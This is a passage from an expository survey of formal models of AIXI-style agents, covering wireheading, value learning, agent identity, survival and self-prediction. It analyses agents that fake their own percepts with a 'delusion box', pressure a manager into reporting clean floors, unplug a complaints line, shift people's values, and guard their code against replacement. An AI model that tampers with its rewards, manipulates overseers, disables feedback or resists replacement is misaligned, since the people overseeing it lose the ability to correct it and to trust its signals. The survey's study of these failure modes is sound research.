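1. The agent outputs a pair (d, a), where d is a program for the box and a is an action in the inner environment.
2. The inner environment responds to a with a percept e. It has no access to d.
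3. The box runs d on e, and the agent receives d(e) in place of e.

At first, d passes every percept on unchanged. The agent can replace d with any other program, including one that ignores e. The agent's own code stays fixed in this part of the work, so replacing d is not self-modification.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan as AIXI does and differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight future steps. They offer "statements" backed by "arguments" instead of theorems, with proofs where possible. They assume that each agent has explored enough to become as confident as necessary that the box exists.

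The reward-seeking agent's utility is the latest reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent assigns probability p to the box existing and expects an average reward of r without the box.

- If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step when the box exists and at worst 0 when it doesn't. The expected reward is at least p.
- If it leaves the box alone, it gets r when the box exists and at best 1 when it doesn't. The expected reward is at most pr + (1 − p).

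Using the box is therefore better once

p > pr + 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1/(2 − r)

For a robot with r = 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. At p = 0.7, for example, using the box is worth at least 0.7, while leaving it alone is worth at most 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65. For a robot that already earns 0.9 by cleaning, the threshold is about 0.91.

The agent will turn to the box by the time it reaches the threshold, but it may do so much earlier, because the derivation assumes the worst outcome for a failed attempt and the best outcome for honest work. If the agent could test the box without losing any of its usual reward, a failed attempt would still earn r, and any probability above zero would be enough for it to try.

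The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 only once, when its percepts show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the robot's goal is to see five clean corridors in a row. Five fake images from the box satisfy the goal in five steps, while real cleaning takes eight. Using the box is worth at least p × 2⁻⁵ and real cleaning at most 2⁻⁸, so the robot uses the box if p exceeds 1/8. If real cleaning also took five steps, the box would have no advantage.

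The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next percept. It makes roughly −log₂ρ mistakes before learning an environment with prior weight ρ. If the building in all its detail has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the agent makes about 1,000 mistakes in learning it. If environments with some delusion box have a total weight of 2⁻²⁰, the agent makes only about 20 mistakes before concluding that it is in one of them. It then sets the box to show the same image forever, which it predicts perfectly.

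The knowledge-seeking agent wants its history to rule out as many possible environments as it can. The agent's own program determines what the box shows, so the agent learns nothing more about the inner environment by watching it. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent won't use the box consistently. Their argument covers a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Hibbard adds the condition that programs in the box can't generate all percepts at random with equal probability. Otherwise, an agent seeking surprises could get an endless supply from random noise.

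Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent is of little use to someone who wants it to do another task, such as cleaning floors. Hibbard objects that its utility function is too specialised, and that seeking knowledge can also lead the agent to do harm, such as taking resources from people.

The reward-seeker can use the delusion box and still observe the world. It has to fake only the reward and can leave the rest of each percept intact, so it can watch for threats to its own code. The goal-seeker and prediction-seeker have to replace what they observe, which is why Ring and Orseau find these two closer to human drug users.

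### Wireheading and self-modification

The name "wireheading" comes from an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. Rats could press a lever to send current into the reward centres of their brains, and they preferred the lever to food. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, notes that people now use the word both for self-delusion, as with the box, and for corrupting whoever or whatever generates the reward. Neither problem requires a change to the agent's utility function.

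| Problem | What the agent changes | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Self-delusion | Percepts on their way to the agent | Tapes a photograph over the lens |
| Corrupting the reward generator | The person or device that sets the reward | Pesters the manager until he reports clean floors |
| Modifying the goal | The utility function | Overwrites its scoring file |

Protection against one of these problems may do nothing about the others. Ring and Orseau point out that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which needs a proof before any rewrite, would still use the delusion box, because using the box requires no rewrite. Conversely, a hedonistic agent would overwrite its utility function even if nobody could tamper with its camera.

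Overwriting the same file can belong in either of the last two rows, depending on how the robot calculates utility. If the robot's utility is whatever number the file sends, the file is a reward generator outside the agent. A realistic robot then expects a perfect score at every step after the edit, so it makes the edit. If its utility is the rule the file contains now, the edit is self-modification, and a realistic robot refuses it, as before. A designer who wants to rely on Theorem 16 has to build the second kind of robot, which applies the rule itself.

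### Utility computed from a learned model

Bill Hibbard replied to Ring and Orseau in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He starts from the idea that people often judge how things are going by what they believe, not by what they see. He can't see his dogs as he writes, but he thinks they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. Watching a film changes what he sees but not how he thinks the dogs are doing.

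His agent computes utility in two steps. It first infers a model of the environment from its history, choosing the program q that makes

P(h | q) × ρ(q)

as large as possible, where ρ(q) is the prior weight of the program. It then works out how likely each course of hidden events z is according to the model, and averages the utilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Suppose the robot has covered its lens with a photograph of a clean corridor, and its model gives a probability of 0.1 that the real corridor is clean. If a clean corridor has a utility of 1 and a dirty one 0, the robot's utility is 0.1, even though the corridor in the image is spotless.

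One of Hibbard's examples, small enough to check by hand, has an environment with a variable s that is either true or false. Every fourth step, s takes a random value, which it keeps until the next draw. The agent sees s unless it switches on a delusion box, which shows it whatever it has chosen to see. At every step it guesses the next value of s and gets a utility of 1 if the guess is right.

The agent first learns the model during a training period. If it switches the box on for a step or two and then off again, the percept returns to its earlier value. Something other than the percept must have stored that value, so the model needs a separate variable for s.

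After training, an agent that keeps the box off can repeat the last value it saw. This guess is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so the average utility is

(3 × 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875

With the box always on, every guess has an even chance and the average is 0.5. The agent therefore does better by looking.

The example rules out only permanent self-delusion. Since the agent knows when chance will reset s, it could turn the box off to look on that one step, keep it on for the other three and still average 0.875. Hibbard's other example also rules out temporary self-delusion, because the hidden state has a 1 per cent chance of leaving its usual sequence at every step, and missing even one observation makes the agent's guesses slightly less accurate.

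These results are compatible with Ring and Orseau's. Hibbard explains in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* that their self-deluding agents have utility functions that depend only on percepts. Such a function can't take into account that the agent blinded itself, because that is an action. A model-based utility function depends on actions as well.

Hibbard acknowledges that this reply has a drawback. The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer directly to any variable in that model. In the example, they use the description "the environment variable that is observed", and a matching procedure later connects it to s. For a robot in an office, the description might consist of text and photographs of floors. The description may match nothing in the learned model, or several things, in which case the agent either fails or keeps learning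 to try to find a match.

The method therefore needs prior assumptions about the environment and doesn't work in every environment. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to make valid assumptions. He presents two examples but doesn't prove that a broad class of agents avoids self-delusion.

Hibbard's explanation also depends on the value of further observation. If the environment is deterministic and the agent has learned it perfectly, the agent neither gains nor loses anything by covering the lens, so it has no reason to keep it clear. Hibbard answers that our universe is not deterministic. Errors in the agent's model are harder to dismiss. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he imagines an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head while trying to dry its hair.

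### Utility that depends on people's judgements

People are poor at writing down their own values, so Hibbard proposes letting the agent learn them. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, the agent's model includes the people in its environment, and utility is an average of the ratings those modelled people would give each future. This makes the delusion box useless to the agent, but the agent can still raise its utility by making people easier to please.

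Hibbard removes the shortcut by having the agent evaluate the future by how people as they were at a fixed date would rate it. The cleaning robot then gains nothing from persuading the manager to like dirt. But people's values also change for good reasons, and the fixed date leaves the agent with outdated ones. If the designers build in regular updates of the date, the agent may remove the updates, because it evaluates its plans by the values it has now.

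In his paper on self-modelling agents, Hibbard lets the date move and adds a check. For each past action, the agent compares two ratings of the same events, one by people as they were before the action and one by people as they were afterwards:

δ = rating by people afterwards − rating by people before

Suppose the manager would have rated a dirty lobby at 0.3, but after a week of the robot's persuasion he rates it at 0.9. The lobby is the same in both cases, so the difference, δ = 0.6, measures the change in the manager. In the strictest version of the rule, an action gets a value of zero if δ is positive at any later time. Looser versions use the average of δ or its trend.

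The check applies to past actions, so it prevents similar ones in future only if the agent's model generalises correctly. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof of this and hopes instead to estimate how likely it is. The rule also doesn't distinguish manipulation from education. If the robot truthfully explains why a new floor polish lasts longer, and the manager comes to value the polished floor more, the explanation also gets a value of zero.

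### An agent that is unsure of its utility function

In Hibbard's scheme, the agent may be uncertain about the world, but its designers have already chosen its utility function. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) allows uncertainty about the utility function too. He argues that agents built to maximise expected reward will often pursue goals that conflict with people's, and proposes "value learners" instead. Their designers must specify what counts as evidence about the right utility function, but don't have to supply the function.

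A value learner has a set of candidate utility functions U and a probability for each, given its history. It scores a history by the average:

u(h) = Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

Dewey's agent averages over possible utility functions, weighting each by its probability. The probabilities change with every piece of evidence, but the rule for changing them stays the same, so the average is a single fixed function of the history. *value learners and wireheading* describes the agent's value system as mutable, which is true only of the probabilities.

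Suppose the robot has two candidates and gives each a probability of 0.5. One rewards cleanliness alone and the other rewards quiet as well.

| Action | Utility if only cleanliness matters | Utility if quiet matters too | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum at full power | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Vacuum quietly | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If the robot waits to hear whether the office workers complain, and a complaint or its absence settles the question, it can choose the better action in each case. Its expected utility is then 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, compared with 0.7 without the information, so it has a reason to listen.

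However, the rule for evidence has to be right. Suppose it treats silence as proof that nobody minds the noise, and the robot can unplug the complaints line. After unplugging it, the robot is certain to hear no complaint, so it vacuums at full power and scores 1.0. A better rule would account for the unplugging and leave the probabilities at 0.5, so unplugging would be worth only 0.7. As with the delusion box, the utility function has to consider how the agent obtained its percepts.

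Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies agents that have an incentive to steer how they acquire their values. He gives conditions under which some types of agent have this incentive, and an example of an "indifferent" agent that lacks it. Hibbard considers the problem part of a wider inconsistency between an agent's utility function and the rest of its definition. For example, an agent that maximises utility under a constraint may act to remove the constraint.

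Value learning also assumes that there are stable values to learn. London and Mohseni (2025) point out that the strongest arguments for maximising expected utility depend on assuming a stable set of values. They report that in bargaining problems, agents that refine their preferences do better than naive maximisers, individually and as a group. If so, a learner that converges on one of its original candidate utility functions could do worse than one that can revise the candidates.

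### When the model is replaced

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the states and objects in an agent's model the agent's ontology. If the utility function is based on this model and the agent replaces it, the function may refer to things that don't exist in the new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan towards its goals.

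In one example, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, and it defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, so it no longer knows which states to prefer.

AIXI avoids such crises because its utility depends only on its percepts, and the set of possible percepts stays the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reward is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate it. Defining utility over the agent's model instead removes the reason that percept-based utility gives it to use a delusion box, but the utility function may then lose its meaning when the model changes.

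De Blanc proposes translating the utility function. He looks for a map φ (phi) that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) × U_old(s′)

where s′ runs over the old states. The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states, and if the models are nearly identical it should match them up almost exactly.

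To find the map, de Blanc's program tries to make each model simulate the other. It takes a state of the new model, translates it into the old one, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back with a second map, ψ (psi). The less this differs from the new model's own prediction, the better the maps. In symbols, the program minimises

Σ D(T_new ‖ ψ T_old φ) + D(A_new ‖ A_old φ) + the same terms with the models exchanged

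Here T gives the result of each action, A gives the probability of each sensor reading, the sum runs over actions, and D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which conflicts with his own description and with the sizes of the matrices.)

He tested the method on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that there are five places. The best map from ten runs of the search was:

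| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The translated ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

A goal in the middle of the corridor translates less clearly into the new model. If the agent had wanted to stand at the old third place, the new utilities would be 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, and it would go to the new fourth place. Suppose its designers chose the old third place because a stain there needed watching, and the agent's sensors can't detect the stain. If the stain is at the new third place, the agent goes to the wrong place. The map can't correct this, because it uses only the structure of the two models, and neither model includes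 the stain.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large models, and assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. A robot that installs a driver for a better camera would break the last assumption.

Two approaches described earlier can also address the problem. Kosoy and Appel define loss over computations, so that it keeps its meaning when the physical description changes. Hibbard's descriptions can be matched again to each new model, but a description may match more than one thing in the new model. If the robot learns that a floor consists of a carpet and the boards beneath it, "clean floor" could refer to either.

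Even a good match may not help if the agent can choose whether to adopt the new model. Hibbard warns that an agent may remove updates to its utility function if they conflict with the approximation it currently uses. A realistic robot whose map leaves out a corridor may therefore keep the incomplete map, because its current utility function assigns no value to cleaning that corridor.

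## Identity and death of an agent that changes

Suppose the cleaning robot has replaced its map, then its control program and finally its scoring file. If the robot tries to survive, it needs a standard for telling which changes leave it the same robot and which end it.

### Four criteria of identity

A successor might count as the same agent if it has its predecessor's code, utility function or policy, or if the predecessor's operation produced it, which we call causal descent. We can test these criteria on three cases. The robot could copy its whole disk onto a second robot, install a faster program that makes the same choices, or install a program with a new goal, such as keeping the building quiet.

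| Criterion | Copy on a second robot | Faster program, same choices | Program with a new goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same code | Same agent | Different | Different |
| Same utility function | Same agent | Same agent | Different |
| Same policy | Same agent | Same agent | Usually different |
| Causal descent | Same agent | Same agent | Same agent |

The code criterion is the strictest, since changing one comment in the source file is enough to end the agent. Relaxing it to "mostly the same code" doesn't work well because similarity, unlike identity, doesn't necessarily carry over from one step to the next. If each of 100 edits rewrites a random 1 per cent of the lines, every version is almost identical to the one before, but the last version has only about 37 per cent of the original lines.

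The criteria based on utility and policy are too generous in a different way, because they count two robots from different factories as one agent if their utility functions or policies happen to match. The two criteria can also conflict. A robot that replaces its goal with "do whatever the original program would have done" has a new utility function but the same policy, so only the policy criterion counts it as the same agent.

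Causal descent rules out the robot from the other factory, but it allows any change, even one into a buggy program that turns in circles. The modeller also has to decide whether an edit by a technician breaks the line of descent.

The copy is a problem for all four. If the original robot is identical with both the one that stays downstairs and the one upstairs, those two must be identical with each other, yet one may be vacuuming while the other is parked. One could avoid this contradiction by counting a successor as the same agent only if it has no rival, but then the robot downstairs would stop being the original as soon as somebody switched on the copy upstairs.

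Koch treats identity as a question of what stays fixed. If a system changes only its low-level rules, we can tie its continuity to the mechanisms and criteria that remain. If it can revise those too, none of them is guaranteed to remain, and Koch leaves open which invariants would make two successive organisations the same system. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) uses operator algebra to make a related argument. It holds that a modification is always relative to something outside the operation, and that the usual structure of self-reference collapses once self-modification also changes that.

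Many formal models don't need to specify whether a modified agent is still the same agent, because identity affects behaviour only if the utility function refers to it. If the utility function depends only on how clean the floors are, for example, the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues has no reason to care whether the cleaner is itself, a copy or a stranger.

### The Simpleton Gambit

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) ask whether agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. They test this with the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment can read the agent's code but not write to it. The environment offers the agent more utility than it could get any other way if the agent turns itself into a simpleton, a program that takes the same action forever.

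Suppose the robot's utility is its reward, it gets 0.6 per step by cleaning, and its discount factor is 0.9. Refusing is worth 6. If it accepts, it gets 0.6 for the present step and 1 for every later step, so accepting is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6. LessWrong's 2020 encyclopedia entry *Simpleton Gambit* concludes that a utility maximiser accepts, but adds that an agent that is wrong about the offer ends up with very little, because it can no longer act. If the offer is genuine with probability p, and a false offer gives no reward after the first step, accepting is worth 0.6 + 9p, so the robot should accept only if p is above 0.6.

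The other agents in the paper seek a goal, accurate predictions or knowledge. Their utility functions and that of the survival agent described below imply when each agent would accept a genuine offer.

| Agent | Accepts if |
|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The promised reward is higher than it could earn by acting |
| Goal-seeking | The simpleton will observe the goal sooner than the agent could reach it |
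| Knowledge-seeking | The promised percepts rule out more hypotheses than its own exploration would |
| Prediction-seeking | The promised percepts are easy to predict, and something still makes the predictions |
| Survival | Never |

The prediction-seeker is the least clear case because the value of the offer depends on where the predictor is. If the agent's utility function contains the predictor, an endless series of identical images gives the simpleton a perfect score. If the running program has to make the predictions, the simpleton makes none and the offer is worthless.

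It is also debatable whether accepting harms the agent. If the offer is genuine, the agent gets more of what its utility function measures, so it loses only by some other standard, such as whether it keeps its intelligence or its code. Theorem 16 doesn't cover the gambit because the rewards depend on which program the agent installs, which violates modification-independence.

### An agent that values only its code

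Ring and Orseau define a survival agent that does use a criterion of identity. Its utility is 1 at each step where its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise, and it looks a fixed number of steps ahead. It would refuse to switch to a faster program that makes the same choices, because its utility depends only on whether its code matches the original.

Such an agent benefits from learning about dangers, but it stops exploring in some environments. Suppose that pressing a button makes the computer delete the robot's program for one step and then restore it. The robot loses one unit of utility each time, so once it considers it likely enough that the button does this, it never presses it again. If someone later rewires the button to shut off the water pipe above the cupboard, the robot won't find out, although the information would help it survive. The restored program is the same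 agent by the code criterion, but it may not be by causal descent, because the deleted program did nothing to bring it about.

Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box, which lets it rewrite its own percepts, behaves exactly like the survival agent. Their proof needs several conditions:

- The environment can run only two programs, the original agent and a simpleton that sets the box to give a reward of 0.
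- The agent can fake the reward without losing any information about the world.
- The agent already knows its environment and acts optimally.
- Both agents look equally far ahead.

The original program always sets the box to give a reward of 1, because that is optimal. The simpleton always gets 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original program was in place, which is also when the survival agent gets its utility. (The proof uses the code from one step earlier than the definition does, which can matter only at the edge of the agent's horizon.) If the reward-seeking agent and the survival agent have the same horizon, they therefore have the same best actions. A reward-seeking robot in this position would stop caring about dirt and spend its effort guarding the cupboard.

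The equivalence depends mostly on the first condition. If the robot could also run a faster program that sets the reward to 1, the reward-seeker would be willing to switch to it, but the survival agent would still refuse. In general, the reward-seeker protects whatever keeps the rewards coming, which need not be its original code. Ring and Orseau take their special case to show that reward-seekers will act like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". That seems plausible for how such agents respond to threats, but the exact equivalence doesn't hold that generally.

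Goal-seekers and prediction-seekers have a harder choice because using the box blinds them to the world. A goal-seeker might first reach a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then start to deceive itself. A prediction-seeker has to observe the world to notice threats, but each observation risks a wrong prediction. Knowledge-seekers also try to stay intact, but survival isn't enough for them, since an agent can survive intact without learning anything.

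### Death as missing probability

AIXI has no code in its environment to protect, but its mathematics contains something that can stand for death. Some of the programs it uses as hypotheses stop producing percepts at some point, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1. The shortfall is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ P(e | h, a)

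where the sum runs over all percepts e. If the robot's belief gives a probability of 0.5 to a clean image and 0.3 to a dirty one, and there are no other percepts, 0.2 is missing.

When the probabilities an agent's model assigns to the next percept sum to less than 1, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. A policy chooses an action only after a percept has arrived, so if no percept comes, the agent never acts again. They prove that an agent that maximises value behaves as if the missing probability led to a state with a reward of 0 forever, because such a state would also add nothing to the expected sum of rewards.

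This hidden zero makes the choice of reward scale matter. In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which option is best, because every option gains or loses the same amount. Here the constant leaves the value of death at zero. Suppose the robot, whose discount factor is 0.9, can either keep working for a reward of 0.5 per step or take an action that certainly kills it.

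| Rewards | Keep working | Die at once | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.5 per step, total 5 | 0 | Works |
| Each reduced by 1 | −0.5 per step, total −5 | 0 | Dies |
| Each reduced by 1, with death as an explicit state | −0.5 per step, total −5 | −1 per step, total −10 | Works |

Martin and colleagues prove that when rewards are non-negative, an agent that knows its true environment avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided that some other action has a positive value. When rewards are negative, the agent takes a fatal action of this kind whenever one exists.

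They suggest using this result as a safety device. A designer could give an agent negative rewards, so that it destroys itself once it is able to, before it improves itself further. The designer would not have to specify a condition that triggers the shutdown. They concede that a suicidal agent is also dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. The device can also fail if the agent can fake its rewards. If the highest possible reward is 0, such an agent can use a delusion box to get 0 at every step. This is worth as much as dying, so the agent has no reason to prefer death. The highest reward would have to stay below 0.

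An agent that has to learn about its environment systematically underestimates its risk of death. Suppose the robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses that predict the same images, but one includes a 10 per cent chance of death at each step and the other includes none. Only the robot's death would be evidence for the dangerous hypothesis, and it can't learn from that. After it has survived 20 steps, the weight of the dangerous hypothesis relative to the safe one has fallen to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so the robot puts its chance of dying at the next step at about 1 per cent, even if the true figure is still 10.

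Martin and colleagues prove that, in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero along the path it actually follows, whatever the true risk. AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it. For example, a robot that always avoids the stairs gets no evidence that falling down them is harmless.

This kind of death is unrelated to the survival agent's. If another program takes control of the robot's wheels while AIXI keeps receiving images, AIXI isn't dead, though the survival agent would count having its code replaced as a loss. If the robot is off overnight and its next image arrives in the morning, no percept is missing from the history. *Mortal Machines* (2025) discusses what mortality could mean for a process that people can copy, pause, reset or erase. The two definitions already differ on some of these cases.

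### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that the shortfall has to mean death, and know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying. A hypothesis that stops producing percepts may have failed as a predictor, in which case the missing 0.2 represents ignorance about what comes next.

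On this reading, the belief stands for a set of probability distributions that differ in how they assign the missing 0.2 to possible futures. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, a generalised average that here equals the policy's expected utility under the worst distribution in the set. If rewards are non-negative and can be 0, the worst future gives no reward, so this value equals AIXI's usual one.

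The readings differ if the lowest reward isn't 0. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction stops before the reward arrives. The weight of step t is 2⁻ᵗ. If the agent always chooses action 2, it reaches the reward at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so its value under the death reading is

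Σ 2 × 2⁻ᵗ × 2⁻ᵗ = 2/3

Under the ignorance reading, the missing futures also count, and the worst of them yield 1 at every step. The predictions stop at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, and the remaining steps then have a total weight of 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾. Summed over t, this adds another 2/3.

| Reading of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |

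The agent plays safe under the first reading and takes the risk under the second. The robot also no longer switches to suicide when every reward falls by 1, because the value of the worst future falls by 1 per step as well. The action that used to mean death is now worth −10, so the robot keeps working, which is worth −5.

Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. An alternative is to rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, which turns 0.5 and 0.3 into 0.625 and 0.375. The robot then ignores the hypotheses that have stopped making predictions. The right treatment depends on what the shortfall represents, which the mathematics of AIXI doesn't determine.

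### An agent as a series of players

If nothing determines whether a robot is the same agent on Tuesday as it was on Monday, we can model the Monday robot and the Tuesday robot as different players in a game. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, 2011) does this for agents whose preferences change over time.

Discounting each further step by the same proportion causes no such shift, but other ways of discounting can. Suppose the robot has enough polish to treat the lobby once. The old coat hardens over time, so the job scores 0.4 on Monday, 0.6 on Tuesday and 1 on Wednesday. Each day, the robot counts a score it would earn that day in full and any later score at half its value.

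| Day of the decision | Polish on Monday | Polish on Tuesday | Polish on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Tuesday | – | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Wednesday | – | – | 1 |

On Monday, the robot prefers to wait until Wednesday to polish, but on Tuesday it prefers to polish at once, although it has learned nothing new. If it discounted by a constant factor of 0.9 per day, it would prefer Wednesday on both days.

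A robot that assumes it will stick to its plan waits on Monday and then polishes on Tuesday. It makes the same mistake as the ignorant agent of Everitt and colleagues. A robot that foresees its own change of preference can work backwards:

1. On Wednesday it would polish, since it has nothing to wait for.
2. On Tuesday it would compare 0.6 now with 0.5 for Wednesday, and polish.
3. On Monday it therefore knows that waiting leads to Tuesday, which it values at 0.3. It polishes now, for 0.4.

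This plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no day's player could do better by departing from it, whatever happened before. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such an equilibrium exists for a broad class of environments and discounting schemes, even if the game never ends. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) uses the same approach for an agent whose discount factor changes, with one player for each time step. The player at step t discounts all later rewards by the factor in force at step t. The later selves of a robot that edits its own discount factor are players of this kind.

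Lattimore and Hutter remark that it isn't always philosophically clear that an agent should play the equilibrium. The lobby example shows why, since all three players would prefer polishing on Wednesday to the equilibrium. Monday's player values polishing on Wednesday at 0.5 and the equilibrium at 0.4, and the other two get nothing if the polish is already gone. They can't reach that outcome because Tuesday's player would use the polish first.

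The robot can avoid this by modifying itself. On Monday, it can log in and install a program that leaves the polish alone until Wednesday. This is worth 0.5 to the robot, compared with 0.4 for polishing at once, so a realistic robot will make the edit. The edit removes the player that would have run the unedited code on Tuesday. The robot's motive is to make sure it will act on its present preferences, which can't arise as a motive in the model of Everitt and colleagues because the discount factor there is constant.

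## How an agent predicts itself and trusts its successor

Monday's robot could work out what Tuesday's robot would do with the polish because it knew Tuesday's preferences and had only three days to consider. In a larger world, an agent needs a general way to forecast its own later actions, though the formal models differ on whether it should forecast them at all. A robot that installs a better planner can't work out the new planner's moves in advance, so it needs some other reason to trust them.

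### Actions as choices and as events

Each of AIXI's hypotheses takes actions as inputs and gives probabilities for percepts, but not for the actions themselves. If AIXI controlled the cleaning robot, it could learn that its commands stop having any effect after someone damages the control program, but not that the damage changes which commands it gives.

Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct alternative, which they call joint AIXI. It treats the whole history, actions included, as one sequence and predicts all of it with a simplicity-weighted mixture. Each hypothesis νᵢ is now a probability distribution over histories. To predict the percept e that follows an action a, joint AIXI averages the hypotheses:

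P(e | h, a) = Σ wᵢ(h, a) × νᵢ(e | h, a)

The weight wᵢ(h, a) is proportional to the prior weight of νᵢ times the probability that νᵢ assigned to the history h and the action a. A hypothesis therefore gains weight if it predicted what the agent has just decided to do.

In an example with invented numbers, two hypotheses have equal weight, that the week is dusty and that it is quiet. The robot usually vacuums in a dusty week and parks in a quiet one. Vacuuming raises the chance of a clean floor by 0.2 in either week.

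| | Probability that the robot vacuums | Clean floor if it vacuums | Clean floor if it parks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusty week | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Quiet week | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |

AIXI learns nothing about the week from its own action. It expects a clean floor with probability 0.6 if it vacuums and 0.4 if it parks, so it vacuums. Joint AIXI treats vacuuming as evidence of a dusty week. It expects a clean floor with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 if it vacuums and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 if it parks. It therefore parks, although vacuuming would make a clean floor more likely in either kind of week.

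Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the world is probably like given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory judges an action only by its effects. The two theories give the same result here once the robot has seen enough dust to know which week it is.

An agent can predict its own actions without treating them as evidence about the environment if its prior treats its policy and the environment as independent. Its predictions of percepts then match AIXI's up to a constant factor. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that keeps all the joint hypotheses but updates their weights only on percepts. This mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI or joint AIXI gives it. They call it "rather fascinating" because it seems to give weight to both decision theories, while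 both are evaluated by the standards of the causal one.

### An environment that copies the action

Joint AIXI can also fail to learn even a simple pattern. Suppose the robot types 0 or 1 at a terminal, and the screen returns the same digit as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct percept falls below some fixed level, say 0.9, infinitely many times.

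Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that joint AIXI assigned to the whole series of correct percepts. After a hundred factors of 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and it tends to zero as the series grows. AIXI's probability for the same series never falls below a positive constant, because its mixture contains the copying environment as one hypothesis, whose weight fixes that constant.

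The actions have to be adversarial, meaning chosen to make the predictor fail. No computer program can generate such a sequence. If a program produced the actions, a slightly longer one would produce both the actions and the copies. The mixture gives that longer program some weight, so the mixture would come to predict the history correctly.

Joint AIXI, like AIXI, lies outside its own hypothesis class, so Wyeth and Hutter can't say much about the actions it would choose. They therefore allow for an adversary. A running joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce a harmful sequence, but nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

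The positive result comes from a small change. Like AIXI's, the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Solomonoff normalisation rescales them:

P̂(e | h, a) = P(e | h, a) / Σ P(e′ | h, a)

With this correction, joint AIXI learns any deterministic environment in its class, meaning that its probability for the correct percept tends to 1. This holds whatever the actions are, provided that the percepts never stop.

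Together, the two results show where the original error lies. Suppose that at a bad moment joint AIXI assigns probability 0.594 to the copy and 0.006 to the other digit. Normalised, the copy has 0.594/0.6 = 0.99. In the long run, the wrong digit's share of the two digits' combined probability goes to zero, so the large shortfall is in the missing 0.4. Joint AIXI keeps assigning this weight to there being no further percept, which Martin and colleagues would interpret as a chance of death.

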